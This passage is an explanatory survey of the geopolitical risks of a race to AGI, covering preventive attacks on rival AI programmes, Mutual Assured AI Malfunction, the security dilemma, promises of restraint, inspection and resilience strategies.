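A state trying to prevent a monopoly would probably have to risk war before anyone knew what AGI could do. A state that already had AGI would know much more about its value, and might hope that AGI would protect it from retaliation. It would also be the stronger side, at least in this technology, and weaker states rarely start preventive wars. These differences probably help explain why Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one.

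The American atomic monopoly is a reason not to think an attack on a rival's AI programme very likely. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during that period, even though it knew what its own bombs could do and that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. States have also usually passed up opportunities to attack nuclear programmes, which are easier to recognise as a threat than a company's AI research.

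Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they say either might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

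A trailing state also has alternatives to an attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, copy its work and then use the technology better. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company, which would give them less reason to fear American success.

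A state with a motive to attack will start a war only if it also decides that force is a good idea. Mueller points out that hostility between governments has always been common, but wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. A state could also attack a rival's AI programme during a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

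### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to bid for dominance, because the attempt would probably fail.

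They preferred this to the alternatives then under discussion. They thought a voluntary halt to dangerous AI work would produce treaties nobody could enforce, and that a government project to win a monopoly would provoke the other great powers. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, their strategy also includes nonproliferation, meaning efforts to prevent the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities such as advanced chips.

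*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race as a series of games. If the two states play only once, the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. This supports the prediction that rivals will turn to sabotage, but it counts against the hope that the threat of sabotage alone will restrain them. A single round also leaves out what happens afterwards, including any retaliation. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

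The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if rivals can recognise one. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty tracking progress towards AGI precisely. A state might therefore attack ordinary commercial research by mistake, or wait for proof until it was too late to act. IAPS, however, expects China to follow American AI work closely, because American projects probably lack the security to keep Chinese intelligence out. But even a spy who can read every report in a laboratory may not know which improvement will make its AI dangerous, because the researchers may not know either.

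It may also be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Mueller thinks threats of retaliation will do little to deter a state that expects to stay hidden. But secrecy also has drawbacks for the attacker, because the victim might mistake the damage for an accident and carry on, or blame the wrong country. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal may achieve less. A government might therefore have to choose between an attack it could deny and one that would stop its rival.

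The danger of escalation is harder to answer. If the victim retaliated only against the attacker's own AI programme, a state that was losing the race might welcome the exchange, which Mueller and two colleagues compare to giving up a rook for an opponent's queen. To deter an attack, the victim would have to threaten something worse, which would make a wider war more likely. Defenders of the scheme can reply that nuclear weapons discourage large, open attacks, and that smaller ones would probably not provoke a nuclear response. Mueller agrees that nuclear retaliation is very unlikely below some level of attack, but he doubts that either side would know that level in advance.

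The scheme also requires each country's AI programme to remain vulnerable. The American AI industry is large, mostly privately owned and has many duplicate parts. According to Mueller, deliberately making it vulnerable would be physically and politically difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the scheme compelling but rejects its reliance on threats of preventive war, and instead proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

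### Whether ambiguity is the danger

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments expect it but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. If Norland builds an AI system to defend its networks and Sudland cannot tell that the system is defensive, Sudland will assume it is meant for attack and build a system of its own. Norland will take this as proof that it was right to worry. Eventually one of them may decide it is safer to strike than to fall behind.

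Her remedy, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is to reach AGI quickly and fairly openly. Companies would not have to publish their models, but governments could track test results, the computing power in use and the electricity it consumed. She also expects AGI to help leaders in a crisis by simulating how an adversary might react to a blockade or sanctions.

A state may not be able to move fast and be open at the same time. Kreps admits that a state could fall behind if it reveals its progress and its rival does not, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, argues that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Some companies used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test one. A faster race could leave governments less time to understand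 what they see.

Burdette and Demelash argue that speed also raises the risk of attack, because a state that expects a rapid and lasting loss of power has a stronger motive to use force. Kreps's proposal for openness is safest if AGI is less decisive than governments feared, since openness would then calm them. If AGI was about to make one country dominant, openness would show the other country that it had to act at once. Bas and Coe found much the same for nuclear programmes, where a rival that can see progress clearly knows when to attack.

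Forecasts differ on how long the ambiguous period will last. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he was nearly right about the pace, the period will be short whatever governments decide, and the case for shortening it further is weak.

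Weisiger and others argue the opposite, that doubt about what AGI could do for an army should make governments cautious. Mueller partly agrees. He expects AI to make events less predictable, but thinks this need not be a severe problem, because when going to war leaders tend to avoid large risks that they recognise. Japan's leaders knowingly took such a risk in 1941, but they thought the alternative was ruin.

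According to another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could either add to the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking risks. The table shows how the effect can depend on what a government believed beforehand. If Sudland was sure that AGI would make Norland dominant and now sees only an even chance of that, the loss an attack would avoid falls from 20 to 10, and Sudland no longer attacks. If Sudland instead used to dismiss AGI as fantasy, but was certain that Norland would exploit any advantage it got, then coming to see an even chance that AGI will make Norland dominant raises the loss an attack would avoid from 0 to 25, and Sudland attacks.

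### Belief and disbelief in AGI

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its real power. If so, a government that believed AGI could disarm a nuclear power might attack even if Fearon is right that it cannot. A leader who believed everything enthusiasts have promised about AGI would see coming second in the race as a threat to national survival.

A RAND exercise gives some evidence that expectations affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, and so excluding some of the officials who might have raised doubts. The participants did not have to bear the consequences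 of their advice, so the exercise is a better guide to how people argue than to what a president would do.

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that if belief in AGI makes war more likely, disbelief should make it less likely. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, so policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction and not start a war over it. But the same complacency could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

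Clark describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments, which is that persuading leaders AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but saying little will leave them unprepared. Clark notes that most people would think it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but does not consider that a complete answer.

Disbelief is also an unreliable protection, because one event can end it. After a shock like Sputnik, a government that had given the subject little thought could come to believe it had only months to act. It would have had no time to work out which of its new fears were reasonable.

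Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He recognises that the US government has little control over what people expect of AGI. AI companies attract investment by making large claims about their technology, and they influence those expectations much more than officials do.

### American planning and Chinese views

In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Holding the exercise would not commit the government to an attack, and participants could well conclude that every option would fail or not be worth the consequences. CNAS also wants the United States to open channels for talks on AI with its allies and with China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up such a channel.

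The two recommendations could interfere with each other. Mueller warns that foreign governments notice whatever fits their suspicions and give more weight to actions than to words. Beijing could easily read an exercise on stopping Chinese AGI as preparation for an attack. But a government that had never studied the question might have to improvise in a crisis, with advisers who all expected the first AGI to be decisive.

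IAPS finds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. If so, they have less reason to fear the American lead or to attack because of it. But this could change quickly if the models kept improving, and IAPS points out that China would then have spent years on other approaches.

There is also evidence that Chinese military researchers see American companies as part of American power. AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, defeated the best human players at the board game Go. Afterwards, these researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to those of the US government, according to a study quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). A Chinese government that reasons this way might treat a commercial product as a military threat, and might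 not believe an American president who said that a company was acting on its own.

### Promising not to exploit AGI

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use AGI to threaten their survival. This strategy, which they call restraint, would not require the United States to slow down or give up its lead. They compare it to the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to give itself the best chance of winning.

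This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would face penalties at home and abroad for breaking the promise. The promise would be convincing only if those penalties outweighed what even an aggressive government could gain by breaking it. Otherwise an aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign rival, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation.

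A sincere promise may also not last, because the next president may want different things and the current one may want more once they can get it. Patell and Guest note that no official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so past behaviour is weak evidence of how anyone would use it.

They suggest ways to make restraint more believable. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and the government could change its rules on war powers and on how officials use AI. They also consider ways to make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage, some of which depend on technology that does not exist yet.

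Norland does not need Sudland's complete trust to make an attack a bad choice, and it needs less trust if Sudland doubts that AGI will make Norland dominant. In the example, if Sudland is sure of that dominance, Norland must convince it that the chance of a dominant Norland exploiting it is below 30 per cent. If Sudland sees only an even chance of dominance, a chance of exploitation below 60 per cent is enough.

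A short lead can also make it easier for the leading power to reassure its rival, even though it gives the leading power a reason to hurry. If China expected to catch up within three years, American promises would only have to hold for that long. Those promises would be least convincing to a government that expected the lead to grow and last, which is also the government most likely to consider an attack.

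Inspection could support such promises, but AI is difficult to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often almost identical. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as separate hardware. A rival could then identify the military systems, but it still would not know what a government intended to do with a civilian model that it could later adapt.

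### Making an attack less useful

Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI infrastructure harder to destroy, so that an attack would achieve less. If AGI depends on enormous data centres, they want a country to have spare ones, protect them all and spread them out. In the table, this moves Sudland from the second row to the fourth, where it is just as frightened but no longer attacks. Mueller favours these measures because they do not threaten anybody.

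These measures are expensive, though, and the country has to pay for them before it knows whether an attack will come. Spreading out data centres and tightening security could also slow AI research, and the companies would resist that if they did not see the danger. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller adds that protection works poorly when an attack has a very low cost to the attacker. If an attack cost Sudland only 5, the fourth row would read 8 against 5, and Sudland would attack despite the poor chance of success.

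Resilience can also make a rival more afraid. If Norland protects its AI programme from disruption, Sudland loses a means of punishing Norland for misusing AGI. Mueller says that a country cannot both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. A government would therefore have to choose between Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme, which depends on vulnerability, and Burdette and Demelash's advice to remove it.

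Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy based on resilience, which they call AGI Rideout. Its aim is for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country gets there first and however fast, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. If the strategy worked, a country that came second would still be safe, and neither side would have much reason to attack in order to come first.

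The hardest part is preparing for weapons that nobody has built. A country can protect a data centre against known dangers, but it can only guess what a rival's AGI might invent, and might have little time to respond if AI progress were very fast. Some countermeasures would also look threatening. A system that could defeat China's new weapons might protect the United States from a Chinese attack or help it attack China, and Chinese planners would have to consider both possibilities.

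AGI Rideout also depends on leaders believing that their country could survive a rival building AGI first. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect a country without AGI gives them some reason to think so. But a government that accepted this argument would have little reason to attack anyway, and one that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would probably not trust its defences enough to let a rival get there first.
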